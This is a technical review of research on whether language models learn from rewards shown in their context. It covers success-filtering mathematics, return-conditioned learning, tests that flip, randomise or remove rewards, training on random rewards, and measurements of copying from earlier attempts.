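The main obstacle was finding a first success for each label. When the researchers began the prompt with one correct example per label, Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B reached 79 percent accuracy on Banking77 with Stochastic, compared with 21 percent without those examples. On TREC, which has only six labels, it reached 88 percent with no examples. Even with one example per label, Llama needed about 3,000 questions on CLINC150 before its accuracy rose noticeably.

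Final accuracy can be misleading in these runs because of the sudden drops. Under Naive+ on the renamed banking labels, Llama finished at 18 percent accuracy with the starting examples and 45 percent without them. But over the whole stream it made 4,704 mistakes with the examples and 7,164 without them, so the last test with the examples probably fell in one of the drops.

Larger models finished higher. For the Qwen2.5 family on Banking77 with its normal labels, the percentages were as follows:

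| Parameters | No history | Naive+ | Stochastic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 14.6 | 28.4 | 36.4 |
| 1.5 billion | 9.2 | 25.8 | 52.4 |
| 3 billion | 9.4 | 53.2 | 61.4 |
| 7 billion | 6.2 | 57.2 | 72.2 |
| 14 billion | 14.4 | 50.6 | 73.0 |
| 32 billion | 14.4 | 51.8 | 77.8 |
| 72 billion | 21.2 | 59.2 | 79.4 |

Most of the rise comes between 0.5 and 7 billion parameters, and with Naive+ there is little further rise after 3 billion. Larger models also improved more steadily. The trend doesn't help us choose between the accounts, because a larger model may just be better at generalising from labelled examples, wherever they come from.

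### Is this just in-context learning?

After the failed attempts are filtered out, the model's context looks like the input for ordinary in-context learning. But as Monea and colleagues reply, the model had to find every correct label itself.

The reply is right that the system as a whole improves by trial and error from a reward. But a separate program uses the reward to delete failures, and the variety in the attempts comes from the temperature or the random choice of examples, both of which the researchers set. The model only guesses and generalises from correct examples, and the second of these is in-context learning. Monea and colleagues similarly credit the learning to exploration and filtering combined with conventional in-context learning in their discussion.

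Their results therefore support the view that a frozen model inside a suitable program can learn from reward. They don't show that the model itself responds to reward, because the program shows it only successes. The program's filtering and the model's imitation can still combine to carry out a real reinforcement learning step.

### How imitating successes improves a policy

Suppose a learner picks action *a* with probability π(*a*), and *a* succeeds with probability *p*(*a*). Over many attempts, the fraction that both use *a* and succeed is π(*a*)*p*(*a*). If the learner keeps only the successes and then picks actions as often as they appear among them, its new policy is

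π′(*a*) = π(*a*)*p*(*a*) / Σ<sub>b</sub> π(*b*)*p*(*b*).

The denominator is the old policy's average success rate. Actions that succeed more often than average become more likely, and the rest become less likely.

For example, a learner could start by choosing equally often among three actions that succeed with probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. In each round, it makes many attempts with its current policy, discards the failures and imitates the successes.

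| Round | Share of 0.2 action | Share of 0.5 action | Share of 0.8 action | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0.50 |
| 1 | 13% | 33% | 53% | 0.62 |
| 2 | 4% | 27% | 69% | 0.69 |
| 3 | 1% | 19% | 79% | 0.73 |

The learner only copies the attempts it is shown, without estimating how good an action is or comparing two actions. Any improvement comes from deleting the failures.

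The gain in average success rate from each round equals the variance of the success rates divided by the average before the round. In the example, the variance is 0.06 and the average is 0.50, so the first round adds 0.06/0.50 = 0.12. Variance is never negative, so a round never lowers the average.

Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, proves a version of this for tasks with many steps. Imitating successes is the exact solution to the problem of maximising a first approximation of the improvement without moving too far from the old policy. Distance here is the χ² divergence, Σ π(*a*)(π′(*a*)/π(*a*) − 1)², which grows quickly when the new policy puts weight on actions that were rare under the old one. For a one-step task, the relative improvement equals this distance exactly. In the example, the ratios π′/π in the first round are 0.4, 1 and 1.6, so the distance is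 (0.36 + 0 + 0.36)/3 = 0.24, and 0.62 is 24 percent higher than 0.50.

The method is cautious and can improve very slowly. In Russo's example, two actions succeed with probabilities 0.495 and 0.505. After one round, the average success rate rises only from 0.5 to 0.50005, because both actions appear almost equally often among the successes. Choosing the better action 99 percent of the time would take about 230 rounds.

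*On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization* (Brun and Sun, 2026) shows that, for a broad class of tasks, repeated rounds converge to the best policy that uses only actions the starting policy sometimes takes. In the three-action example, the average approaches 0.8. If a fourth action succeeded 95 percent of the time but the learner never tried it, that action would never enter the store, and the average would still approach 0.8. This is why Monea and colleagues needed a high temperature or random contexts as well as a filter.

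One of their side experiments shows that learning can fail without enough variety. To save computation, they kept a fixed set of eight contexts and added each new success to a random few of them. With Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model, one context became so biased towards one label that the model predicted nothing else. The bias spread to the other contexts and accuracy collapsed. With 32 or more contexts, the same model learned.

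The formula idealises what happens in a language model's context by assuming that the learner copies actions exactly as often as they appear and that each round uses fresh successes. In the experiments, the store also keeps successes from earlier, worse policies, which slows the change. Labelling is an easy case, though. Each question has one right label, so *p*(*a*) is 1 for that label and 0 for all others, and a single round moves all the weight to it. The hard parts are finding the right label and recognising when a new question is of the same kind.

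Imitating past results doesn't always come with such a guarantee. In *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal*, Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues (2022) study methods that label each attempt with the outcome it reached and then imitate the relabelled attempts. They show that these methods do not necessarily improve the policy, though a simple change guarantees improvement under some assumptions. Russo's learner instead fixes one definition of success in advance and discards the attempts that don't meet it.

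### When the success was luck

The guarantee covers the probability of success, however the program defines success. If rewards are graded and the program keeps only the attempts with high rewards, the learner becomes more likely to earn a high reward, but its average reward can fall.

Suppose action A pays 10 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing, for an average of 1, while action B always pays 2. A learner that picks each half the time earns 1.5 on average. If the program keeps only episodes that paid more than 5, it discards every episode with B and keeps only the wins from A. The learner imitates those episodes, always picks A, and now earns 1 on average.

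The filter worked by its own standard, since it raised the chance of a payment above 5 from 5 percent to 10 percent. But the learner never saw the ninety attempts at A that paid nothing, so from its history A appeared always to pay 10.

Changing the threshold can fix this case, but someone has to know where to put it. If the program keeps everything above 1, the store holds ten attempts at A and a hundred at B, and the learner earns 1.91. A safer rule is to weight each attempt by its reward, as Brun and Sun do for graded rewards. A's hundred attempts then have a total weight of 100 and B's have 200, so the learner picks B two times out of three and earns 1.67. Repeated rounds move it towards B. Russo finds that, in general, a threshold on the return can speed up improvement, but the learner may end up optimising something other than the true objective.

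The labelling experiments don't involve this kind of luck. If the model guesses "declined transfer" at random and is right, the same guess will be right the next time such a question comes up. Russo notes that writing text is also deterministic in this sense, because each word the model picks is added to the text. Luck comes from the score or the surroundings, for instance when another model grades an essay erratically or when a game has random events. Some prompt-optimisation systems show a model only its top-scoring earlier prompts, and when the scores are noisy, some of those prompts may have scored well by luck.

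### Asking a model for a high return

An older line of research applied the same idea during training. Decision Transformer, a method from 2021, trains a network on recorded episodes to predict each action from what came before it and the return over the rest of the episode. To get good behaviour, the user specifies a high return, and the network produces the actions that went with high returns in its data. It doesn't learn a separate estimate of how good each action is.

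Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, work out which policy this produces when data are unlimited. If β is the policy that generated the data and *g* is the requested return, the network's policy in situation *s* is

π(*a* | *s*) = β(*a* | *s*) · P(*g* | *s*, *a*) / P(*g* | *s*).

This is the filtering formula with "earned exactly *g*" in place of "succeeded", and it has the same weakness. In one of the paper's examples, an action always gives a reward slightly below 1, and another gives 1 very rarely and 0 otherwise. A network given a target return of 1 always picks the second, since only that action ever gives 1.

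Asking for a different return solves that example but not all of them. Suppose one action succeeds 90 percent of the time and another 10 percent, and the data come from a player who chose the good action only one time in ten. Successes with the good action make up 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 of the data, and successes with the bad one make up 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. A network asked for success therefore picks each action half the time and succeeds in 50 percent of episodes, although 90 percent is possible. This is still a large improvement on the player's 18 percent, but the result of a single round depends heavily on whose attempts are in the data. A learner that collected new attempts with its improved policy and filtered again would reach 82 percent.

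*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) gives a gambling example in which the problem is worse. One action always pays 1, and another pays 1 about half the time but loses 2.5 on average. When the player in the data picks all the actions equally often, two-thirds of the episodes that paid 1 come from the safe action and one-third from the gamble. A network asked for a return of 1 copies those proportions and earns ⅔ × 1 − ⅓ × 2.5, or about −0.17, on average. More data doesn't help, because the proportions stay the same.

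Paster and colleagues trace the problem to the filtered data, in which gambles always win. No policy could achieve that in the real environment. Paster and colleagues prove that a model trained this way can reliably reach a requested outcome only if knowing the outcome gives no extra information about how the environment behaved. A return that depends on a coin toss doesn't meet this condition, because it gives information about how the coin landed.

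Their remedy, a method called ESPER, groups episodes by what the player did, ignoring the effects of chance as far as possible, and labels each episode with the average return of its group. The gamble's wins and losses then fall in the same group and are all labeled −2.5. On three tasks with random events, scaled so that 1.0 is the best possible average, ESPER scored 1.0 on the gamble, 0.99 on Connect Four and 0.81 on the number puzzle 2048, while Decision Transformer scored −0.02, 0.80 and 0.57. A program that filters a language model's history could likewise average repeated attempts before deciding which ones to keep, but the average would have to include the failures.

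Return conditioning can fail even when luck plays no part. Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove that it finds nearly the best policy if the environment is almost deterministic and the data contain enough episodes with the requested return. In long tasks, such episodes can be too rare. They construct a deterministic task with *H* steps in which an episode good enough to teach the right first move occurs with probability at most 10<sup>−H/2</sup>, or one in ten billion for 20 steps. Return conditioning also can't in general join the good first half of one episode to the good second half of another. Methods that estimate the value of each action in each situation can do this, and they did better on most of the benchmark datasets in the study, especially on mazes where good routes had to be pieced together.

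A filter that keeps or deletes whole attempts also has this limitation. In the Game of 24, it would delete an attempt that went wrong only in its last step, so the model would not see the good steps before it.

This suggests that failures should be worth keeping if the learner can use them. Brandfonbrener and colleagues compare return conditioning with a simpler method that imitates only the episodes with the highest returns. In their analysis, return conditioning does better when poor episodes still contain useful information about the task, which the simpler method discards. Naive and Naive+ differ in a similar way, since Naive keeps every answer with its verdict and Naive+ keeps only the successes. Naive's prompt tells the model that it must answer correctly, which in effect asks for the kind of answer that earned a good verdict. A network trained on returns has learned what such a request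 means, but the language models in Monea's experiments had no such training, and they did better with Naive+.

### Filtering whole learning histories

Filtering can also happen before a network is trained. In *Filtering Learning Histories Enhances In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) train small networks to improve in context by imitating records of another program's learning. Each record, or learning history, covers a reinforcement learning program's progress on one task, from its first episodes to its last. If the program learned badly, the network copies that too.

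The method scores each history on improvement and stability, weighted equally. To measure improvement, it adds the average return to the gap between the best and worst returns, then divides the sum by twice the highest return available in that task. Stability is 1 minus the average drop between consecutive episodes, measured as a fraction of that highest return. The method adds the two parts and keeps each history with a probability that rises linearly from 0 for the lowest score to 1 for the highest.

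For example, take three histories in a task where the highest return is 10:

| Returns over three episodes | Improvement | Stability | Total | Chance of being kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 5, 10 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.75 | 100% |
| 8, 8, 8 | 0.40 | 1.0 | 1.40 | 30% |
| 0, 10, 5 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 0% |

This filter selects histories that show improvement, so it ranks the history that starts with a failure above the one that was good throughout. A history can show improvement only if it includes the earlier, worse episodes. The filter is therefore close to the opposite of Naive+, which deletes every failure and, with it, any record of how the learner improved afterward.

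Chen and colleagues added the filter to three existing training methods and tested them on four small navigation tasks, in which the network must find a goal it can't see. Average returns rose by 9 to 12 percent. When they replaced 30 percent of the learning programs with ones that acted at random, the average gains grew to between 12 and 28 percent. On eight simulated robot-arm tasks, the gains averaged 12 percent for one method and 46 percent for another, though returns fell slightly in two of the sixteen comparisons. Each result comes from three runs. On the one task where they varied how histories were scored, a mix of improvement and stability worked better than improvement alone or a score based almost entirely on stability.

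## Experiments that flip, randomize or remove the reward

A direct way to test whether a model uses the reward printed beside each attempt is to keep the attempts and alter only the rewards. A program that deletes failures cannot show this, because it changes which attempts the model sees. Three groups have run versions of the direct test, and their results seem to conflict. Monea and colleagues found that a model lost most of its improvement when the verdicts on its answers were missing or inverted. Song and colleagues saw scores drop when they set every reward to zero. Kwon and colleagues found that models did almost as well with flipped, random or missing rewards as with true ones.

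### What each change takes away

Suppose a prompt contains three programs that passed 20, 50 and 90 percent of their tests. Flipping the scores to 80, 50 and 10 percent reverses the programs' ranking. Random scores look real but carry no information about the programs. Removing the scores removes both the information and the appearance of feedback. Setting them all to zero, like flipping them, gives false information, because it marks even the good programs as failures.

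A model that learns from reward should do worse with random or missing scores than with true ones, and worst with flipped ones. Kwon and colleagues expect a reinforcement learner with flipped rewards to do no better than a model with no history. That standard is too strict for a model that improves from both the attempts themselves and their rewards, because flipping the rewards would remove only part of its improvement. It is more useful to measure how much of the improvement disappears.

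### Verdicts on labelled questions

Monea and colleagues ran their reward tests with Llama 3.1 8B on two of their labelling tasks, Banking77 and CLINC150. The model received a message such as "'declined transfer' is the correct answer! Good job!" after a right guess, or a message that the label was wrong.

In the inverted condition, Monea and colleagues seem to have stored every answer and inverted only the text of the verdict, since they label the condition "inverted positive and negative". If the program had instead inverted the verdicts before deciding what to store, the history of "successes" would have consisted entirely of wrong answers. It would then be strange that accuracy on CLINC150 rose from 25 to 45 percent. The fair comparison is therefore with the runs that stored every answer with its true verdict, not the filtered runs that reached 66 and 81 percent.

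The table gives the final accuracy, in percent, for Stochastic, the method that shows the model a random tenth of its history.

| History shown to the model | Banking77 | CLINC150 |
|---|---|---|
| No history | 17.2 | 24.6 |
| Every answer, true verdicts | 45.8 | 58.2 |
| Every answer, one verdict in ten inverted | 39.4 | 58.6 |
| Every answer, all verdicts inverted | 28.2 | 44.8 |
| No verdicts | 30.8 | 38.8 |

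With true verdicts, Stochastic's accuracy rose by 29 points on the banking questions and by 34 on CLINC150. Without verdicts it still rose by 14 points on each task, two-fifths to a half of the improvement with true verdicts. With inverted verdicts it rose by 11 and 20 points. Monea and colleagues describe the gains without true verdicts as negligible, which is too strong for Stochastic but right for Naive, the method that puts the whole history in the prompt. Its accuracy without verdicts fell from 16 to 3 percent on the banking questions.

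Some of that remainder probably comes from the label names, because even a history of guesses without verdicts shows the model which labels exist. When the labels were arbitrary numbers, the model did not improve without verdicts, which fits this explanation.

The model still scored 18 points higher with true verdicts than with inverted ones on one task, and 13 points higher on the other. With 500 test questions, the sampling error on each figure is only about 2 points. So an 8-billion-parameter model can respond to the content of a reward in its context.

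Inverting one verdict in ten lowered performance by 6 points on the banking questions but did not lower it on CLINC150. Monea and colleagues take this as a sign that the method would still work despite the mistakes people make when they give feedback. But they tested it only with every answer stored, and a filter that keeps only successes would be more fragile. Llama starts out right about 17 times in 100. If one verdict in ten is wrong, the filter would keep about 15 right answers and 8 wrong ones from every 100, so roughly a third of the early history would be mistakes.

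### Setting every reward to zero

Song and colleagues used larger models and a cruder change, setting all rewards to zero in the Game of 24, the writing task and ScienceWorld. They report that performance dropped, but they show this only as curves of the best score so far and give no numbers.

In the Game of 24, a grade of 0 marks a dead end, so a model that uses the grades should avoid even a promising first step if it was graded 0. The drop in performance may come from these misleading zeros as well as from the loss of useful information. Either way, the model must have responded to the rewards, contrary to the view that it ignores them. A run with shuffled rewards would have separated the two causes.

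Song and colleagues also studied the attention heads in Qwen3-32B as it processed earlier attempts at the writing task. These components determine how much the model draws on each piece of earlier text. For each of 100 writing problems, the researchers took five earlier attempts and randomly gave each one a reward of 1 or 10. They then compared each head's attention to an attempt with its attention when all the rewards were 1.

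Song and colleagues examined 2,048 attention heads and found 597 whose attention correlated with the reward. About 100 would have passed the same statistical threshold by chance. Of the 597 heads, 348 attended to attempts with low rewards and 249 to attempts with high ones. They see a parallel with reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from failures as well as successes.

Because the rewards were random, the quality of the attempts cannot explain the pattern. The reward text itself changes how the network processes the attempts beside it. That change could be small. With 500 observations per head, a correlation of 0.09 passes the threshold but accounts for less than 1 percent of the variation in attention. The experiment also did not measure whether the random rewards changed the next passage the model wrote. Its results are therefore compatible with what Kwon and colleagues believe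 they found, a model that processes its rewards but hardly changes its output in response.

### Kwon's test with a growing history

Kwon and colleagues define the context in episode *t* as

*C*<sub>t</sub> = (φ(τ<sub>1</sub>, *r*<sub>1</sub>), φ(τ<sub>2</sub>, *r*<sub>2</sub>), …, φ(τ<sub>t−1</sub>, *r*<sub>t−1</sub>)),

where φ is the rule that turns a trajectory τ and its reward *r* into text. In direct ICRL, φ is a fixed template that writes out both. Kwon and colleagues leave out methods like Reflexion, in which φ is another call to the model, because the written reflections would add differences they could not control.

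They compared four versions of the reward.

| Condition | Reward shown beside attempt τ<sub>t</sub> |
|---|---|
| True | *R*(τ<sub>t</sub>), the reward it earned |
| Flipped | *r*<sub>max</sub> − *R*(τ<sub>t</sub>) + *r*<sub>min</sub> |
| Random | A value drawn at random from the rewards that occur in the task |
| Trajectory only | None |

The tasks were ScienceWorld and two sets of short Python problems, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, where the reward is the share of tests a program passes. Qwen-3.5-9B, a small open model, worked on 40 tasks from each benchmark with three random seeds. It had 50 attempts at each programming problem and 10 at each ScienceWorld task. For programming problems, the prompt contained at most ten earlier attempts, chosen at random when there were more than ten.

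With true rewards, the model clearly outperformed the baseline, which was the same model without a history, on all three benchmarks. Its curve was almost the same with random rewards or no rewards as with true rewards. With flipped rewards, its curve was slightly lower on the programming tasks, but still much closer to the true-reward curve than to the baseline. Llama 3.1 8B gave similar results on ScienceWorld.

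Kwon and colleagues used paired tests across the 40 tasks to compare scores in the last episode. On ScienceWorld, where final scores span about 80 points, scores with true rewards were 2.0 points higher than with missing rewards and 0.8 points lower than with random rewards. On the programming problems, true rewards led by 0.5 to 3.7 percentage points. None of the six differences was statistically significant.

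The tests don't rule out a moderate effect. On HumanEval+, the 95 percent interval for the advantage of true over missing rewards runs from −5.6 to 13 percentage points, and a 13-point gain would matter. Kwon and colleagues call the conditions "indistinguishable" but say they have not proved that the effect is zero. They also don't test true against flipped rewards, where an effect should be largest.

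In one run, Kwon and colleagues replaced the numerical ScienceWorld rewards with four verbal grades, "failure", "partial failure", "partial success" and "success". Flipped rewards then led to worse results than true ones, although the results had been indistinguishable with numbers. They conclude that a reward in words is easier for the model to read, but maintain that the influence of the attempts themselves still hides most of the reward's effect, noting that the scores with flipped grades did not fall steadily.

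Rewards also mattered when a program used them to choose which earlier attempts went into the prompt. On the programming tasks, prompts built from the highest-scoring attempts worked better than prompts built from the lowest-scoring ones. This agrees with Monea's filtering results.

### Kwon's test with a fixed history

In the runs above, each condition produced its own later attempts, so the histories could diverge. Kwon and colleagues removed this difference by sampling five attempts at each problem in advance and showing the same five under every condition. The model wrote five new programs for each history, and they averaged the scores over three seeds. They tested six models on 30 problems from each of the two programming benchmarks, for a total of 360 model-problem pairs.

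A pair counts as "no improvement" if its score with true rewards did not exceed the baseline, which is its score without a history. It counts as "reward-sensitive" if the true-reward score beat the baseline, the random-reward score and the flipped-reward score, and as "reward-agnostic" if it beat the baseline but did not beat at least one of the other two. The table adds up the results from the two benchmarks.

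| Model | No improvement | Reward-agnostic | Reward-sensitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-4B | 50 | 8 | 2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50 | 8 | 2 |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 41 | 17 | 2 |
| GPT-5-nano | 23 | 35 | 2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 21 | 37 | 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 28 | 28 | 4 |
| All | 213 | 133 | 14 |

Only 14 of the 360 pairs (4 percent) were reward-sensitive. Kwon and colleagues take this as strong evidence that reward content has little direct influence, but the figure is less informative than it looks.

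The 213 pairs without improvement provide no evidence about why improvement happens, so the right total to compare with 14 is 147, the number of pairs in which the history helped. Even 147 is low, because if the history made no difference and scores never tied, the true-reward version would still beat the baseline in about half of the 360 pairs, or 180.

If the three kinds of reward were interchangeable and their scores never tied, each would have the highest score in a third of all cases. Among cases where the true reward has already beaten the baseline, it should have the highest score even more often, because those cases are selected for good true-reward scores. So at least 49 of 147 cases should be reward-sensitive. The observed 14 is about six standard deviations below that, which is far too low to be due to chance.

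Ties are a more likely explanation than harm from true rewards, because the rules count every tie as reward-agnostic and nothing else in the study suggests that true rewards are harmful. A good model that gets a perfect score with true, random and flipped rewards produces a three-way tie. The pair then counts as an improvement even if the model scores only slightly lower without a history, because Kwon and colleagues set no minimum size.

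If the rewards made no difference, and true rewards won a third of the untied cases, 14 wins would imply about 42 untied cases and 105 ties. If there were 120 ties instead, true rewards would have won 14 of 27 untied cases, which is more than a third and would point to a real effect. The published counts fit both possibilities, because Kwon and colleagues do not report how many cases were ties or how close the scores were to the maximum.

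The pattern across models is consistent with scores hitting a ceiling. The two GPT-5 models and Gemini accounted for 108 of the 147 improving cases, and only 8 of those were reward-sensitive. The two smallest models improved in 20 cases, of which 4 were reward-sensitive, a higher share but from very few cases. A ceiling on average scores can't fully explain the results for Qwen-3.5-9B, which passed only about a quarter of the tests on MBPP+ in a related experiment. However, it could still reach the maximum on the problems where the history helped.

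Counting individual problems in the growing-history runs gives a different result. On MBPP+, about half of the problems that improved were reward-sensitive by the same definition. Kwon and colleagues describe this as "only" half, but chance would produce about a third if there were no ties, so the result leans towards a small real effect of reward.

### Prompts and the limits of the claim

A model might use rewards only when instructed to. Kwon and colleagues state in their abstract that their result holds under instructions to explore, to exploit or to reason about rewards. But the score curves in the body of the paper use only one standard prompt per benchmark, which they list as a limitation.

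Kwon and colleagues' appendix contains two relevant variations. One is an "anti-prompt" that warns the model not to imitate repeated failures and tells it to try "a meaningfully different direction from the shown history". The other has the model write a short thought about the history before writing its program. They used both to measure how often the model copies earlier attempts, but they show no score curves comparing true and false rewards for either. It is therefore still unknown whether a better prompt would make the scores depend on the reward.

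Results from Song and colleagues hint that instructions on how to use the rewards might help. They tested a version of their method that gave the model rewards but no instruction to explore or exploit. That version is not among the three they name as the best, all of which told the model what to do with its scored attempts.

### Why the three groups disagree

| | Monea | Song | Kwon |
|---|---|---|---|
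| Task | New question each time, same labels | Same problem again | Same problem again |
| Attempts | 10,000 | 50 in the puzzle and writing tasks | 10 or 50 |
| Model | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini | Qwen-3.5-9B; five more with a fixed history |
| Form of reward | Sentence | Number | Number, with one run in words |
| Instruction | Use the feedback to predict better | Achieve a higher reward | None for programs; imitate high returns in ScienceWorld |
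| Change to reward | Inverted, partly inverted, removed | All set to zero | Flipped, random, removed |

Model size alone can't explain why these results differ, because Llama 3.1 8B behaved differently in two of the studies. It depended heavily on true verdicts when it labelled questions but hardly at all on true returns in ScienceWorld, so the task, the wording or the length of the history must matter. Size may matter too, and Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that they tested no model above 100 billion parameters.

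The task probably matters most. In the labelling experiments, the model needs the verdicts to know which old labels it can reuse. An earlier Python program for the same problem is useful even without a score, because a model that can program can often find the mistake by itself, and a score of 0.3 adds little.

A model that can judge the attempts itself also has good reason to disregard a reward of zero for a plainly correct program. It would then look insensitive to reward, even if it could learn from reward on a task it didn't understand.

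The number of attempts has the same effect. Over 10,000 questions, a model can learn a lot about 77 or 150 labels from true verdicts, and a random tenth of the history still contains hundreds of those verdicts. Ten programs with ten scores give it much less to learn from. If most of the ten failed every test, the true scores don't rank those programs.

In ScienceWorld, the problem may have been that the model had too few good earlier attempts to identify from the rewards. A fatal mistake can lower the score by 100 points. In one of Kwon's fixed-history experiments, Qwen-3.5-9B averaged −32 points even with ten earlier attempts in its prompt, while GPT-4.1 mini in Song's study reached an average best return of 88.

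These experiments suggest that small models can use rewards in their context when the rewards contain information the models could not otherwise get. When the models retry the same problem and can learn much of what they need from their earlier attempts alone, the rewards add little. Song's zero-reward result allows for a larger effect in bigger models with clearer instructions, but none of the three studies gave a large model flipped or random rewards and measured its later scores.

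### Random labels in ordinary in-context learning

Kwon and colleagues see their result as a repeat of a 2022 finding about in-context learning by Min and colleagues, who showed that examples in a prompt still help when their labels are random. A prompt for judging film reviews might contain several reviews, each labeled "positive" or "negative" by coin toss. By Kwon's account, the examples help mainly through their format and the kind of text they contain, and the correctness of the labels matters much less. If rewards work like such labels, direct ICRL is a special case of in-context learning with an extra field in the template.

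Monea's test without verdicts is the closest match to that experiment. The history consists of questions with the model's own labels, most of them wrong at the start, and nothing marks the wrong ones. As with the random labels, the history still helped, by 14 points on each task. Monea and colleagues cite the same research and argue that the mere presence of relevant text cannot explain their results. Their figures for Stochastic suggest that it explains part of the improvement and that the verdicts explain the rest.

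The analogy is limited because a model can use the labels in a film-review prompt, which are examples of what it should write next, by copying them. A reward is a comment on an attempt, so using it takes an additional step. It is therefore less surprising for a model to be insensitive to rewards than to labels, and the two kinds of insensitivity may have different causes.

*Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (Wei et al., 2023) also complicates the earlier finding about labels. It reported that large models follow flipped labels even when these contradict what the models learned in training, while small models tend to keep to their prior knowledge. If the same holds for rewards, flipped scores would hurt a large model much more than they hurt Qwen-3.5-9B. That would be evidence that the large model uses rewards, so a flipped-reward test on a large model is the most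 informative experiment still missing.

### Random rewards when the weights do change

Language models trained by changing their weights sometimes keep improving even when their rewards are meaningless. This contradicts the assumption behind the reward tests, that a real reinforcement learner would stop improving.

In the standard procedure, the model writes several answers to a question and receives a reward for each one. The training program then makes answers with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. In its simplest form, the update to the weights is

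Σ<sub>i</sub> (*r*<sub>i</sub> − *r̄*) ∇<sub>θ</sub> log π<sub>θ</sub>(*a*<sub>i</sub>),

where *r*<sub>i</sub> is the reward for answer *a*<sub>i</sub>, *r̄* is the average reward in the group, and the last factor is the direction that makes *a*<sub>i</sub> more likely. If a coin toss decides each reward, *r*<sub>i</sub> − *r̄* averages zero for every answer, good or bad. The updates should then cancel over many tosses, with no systematic push towards correct answers.

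Shao and colleagues nevertheless reported that some models improved at reasoning tasks after training on random rewards. In *Mirage or Method?*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) investigated when this happens by training two models with correct, random and incorrect rewards and testing them on mathematics and logic. The table shows some of their results as percentages of problems solved.

| Model | Test | Before training | Correct | Random | Incorrect |
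|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | MATH500 | 40.8 | 71.0 | 57.5 | 57.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | KOR-Bench, Operation | 27.2 | 82.4 | 53.6 | 60.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | SynLogic puzzles | 1.5 | 42.6 | 10.2 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MATH500 | 32.5 | 38.6 | 26.8 | 26.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | KOR-Bench, Operation | 60.4 | 76.0 | 69.2 | 70.0 |

With random rewards, Qwen improved about 55 percent as much on the MATH500 problems as it did with correct rewards. Llama kept a similar share of its improvement on the labelling tasks when the verdicts were removed, but random rewards made it worse at the MATH500 problems.

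Wu and colleagues attribute the difference to how well a model can already do a task, which they measure by whether at least one of several answers is correct. Almost any training may bring out an ability the model already has, but a model without that ability needs correct rewards.

A competing explanation is that Qwen had seen the test problems before. Given the first 60 percent of a MATH500 problem, it reproduced the rest word for word in 21 percent of cases. Wu and colleagues found that it didn't do this for the Operation problems, yet random rewards still doubled its score on them. Memorised test problems therefore can't explain the whole effect.

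In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) isolate the effect of the model's starting state. They took two versions of the language model OLMo-2, one saved at the end of general pre-training and the other after a small amount of further, more focused training. They then trained both on the same answers with the same random rewards. When the earlier version had written the answers, it gained 0.6 percentage points on average over 16 runs, and the later version gained 4.5. When the later version had written them, the earlier and later versions gained 2.9 and 13.7 points, respectively.

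The average gains come from very uneven runs. With the earlier version's answers, the later version's best run rose from 13.5 to 80 percent, a gain of 66.5 points. The gains of all 16 runs sum to about 72 points, so the other fifteen together gained only about 5.5. This is roughly what we would expect if random rewards usually don't help a model but occasionally help it a lot. With the later version's own answers, the improvement was spread over more runs, so occasional luck can't explain all of it.

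In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random word pieces. When the prompt still instructed the model to solve a mathematics problem and show its reasoning, the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5 to 68.5 percent on real problems. Without that instruction, no run exceeded 23 percent. Neither the questions nor the rewards contained information about correct answers, so the improvement must have come from abilities that the instruction brought out and the training strengthened. Kwon's attempts without rewards may help a frozen model in a similar way, by prompting it to give the kind of answer the task requires.

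These results weaken the argument that a process is not reinforcement learning if false rewards still produce improvement. The training program in these experiments certainly used the rewards, since people wrote the update rule, yet models still improved when the rewards were meaningless. The results don't make it any more likely that in-context improvement is reinforcement learning, though. A frozen model has no known update rule, and the main evidence that could show one exists is a change in behaviour when the rewards change.

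Correct rewards beat random and incorrect ones in every comparison in the table above, usually by a wide margin, but in Kwon's experiments the margin was too small to detect. The gap also narrows in weight training when a model has little room to improve. On the Counterfactual problems in KOR-Bench, Llama started at 86.4 percent and reached 88.8 percent with correct rewards and 87.2 percent with random ones. Those figures alone give little reason to think that the training used its rewards, although it did.

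## Measurements of copying and credit assignment

A model can pass the same tests by copying a program from its context or by writing a new one, so its score doesn't show which it did. Kwon and colleagues found that altering the rewards hardly changed the scores, and then measured copying directly. Copying should depend on an attempt's reward if the model is performing reinforcement learning, but not if it is imitating.

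### Two ways to measure copying

For each programming problem, Kwon and colleagues put ten of Qwen-3.5-9B's own attempts into its prompt, then tracked the lowest- and highest-scoring ones.

Their first measure is the leave-one-out difference. It compares the probability of an attempt τ* when the history *M* contains it with its probability when the history contains only the other nine:

ΔLOO(τ*) = log π<sub>θ</sub>(τ* | *q*, *M*) − log π<sub>θ</sub>(τ* | *q*, *M* without τ*).

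Kwon and colleagues average this over the tokens in the program. A value of 0.416 means that showing the program makes its tokens about 1.5 times as probable on average.

The second measure is the replay rate, the share of newly written programs that match an attempt in the history. The researchers sampled 500 programs per condition and compared their syntax trees, which record a program's structure but not its layout, with those of the attempts. With no history in the prompt, 16.3 percent of the new programs matched one of the ten attempts, because the model often writes the same few programs. With the ten attempts in the prompt but no rewards, the rate was 34.3 percent.

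The table shows both measures for the two tracked attempts.

| Prompt | Replay of worst attempt (%) | Replay of best attempt (%) | ΔLOO, worst | ΔLOO, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No history | 0.7 | 1.1 | – | – |
| Attempts without rewards | 3.1 | 1.8 | 0.42 | 0.16 |
| True rewards | 2.5 | 3.0 | 0.36 | 0.17 |
| Tracked attempt's reward flipped | 3.0 | 1.6 | 0.47 | 0.15 |
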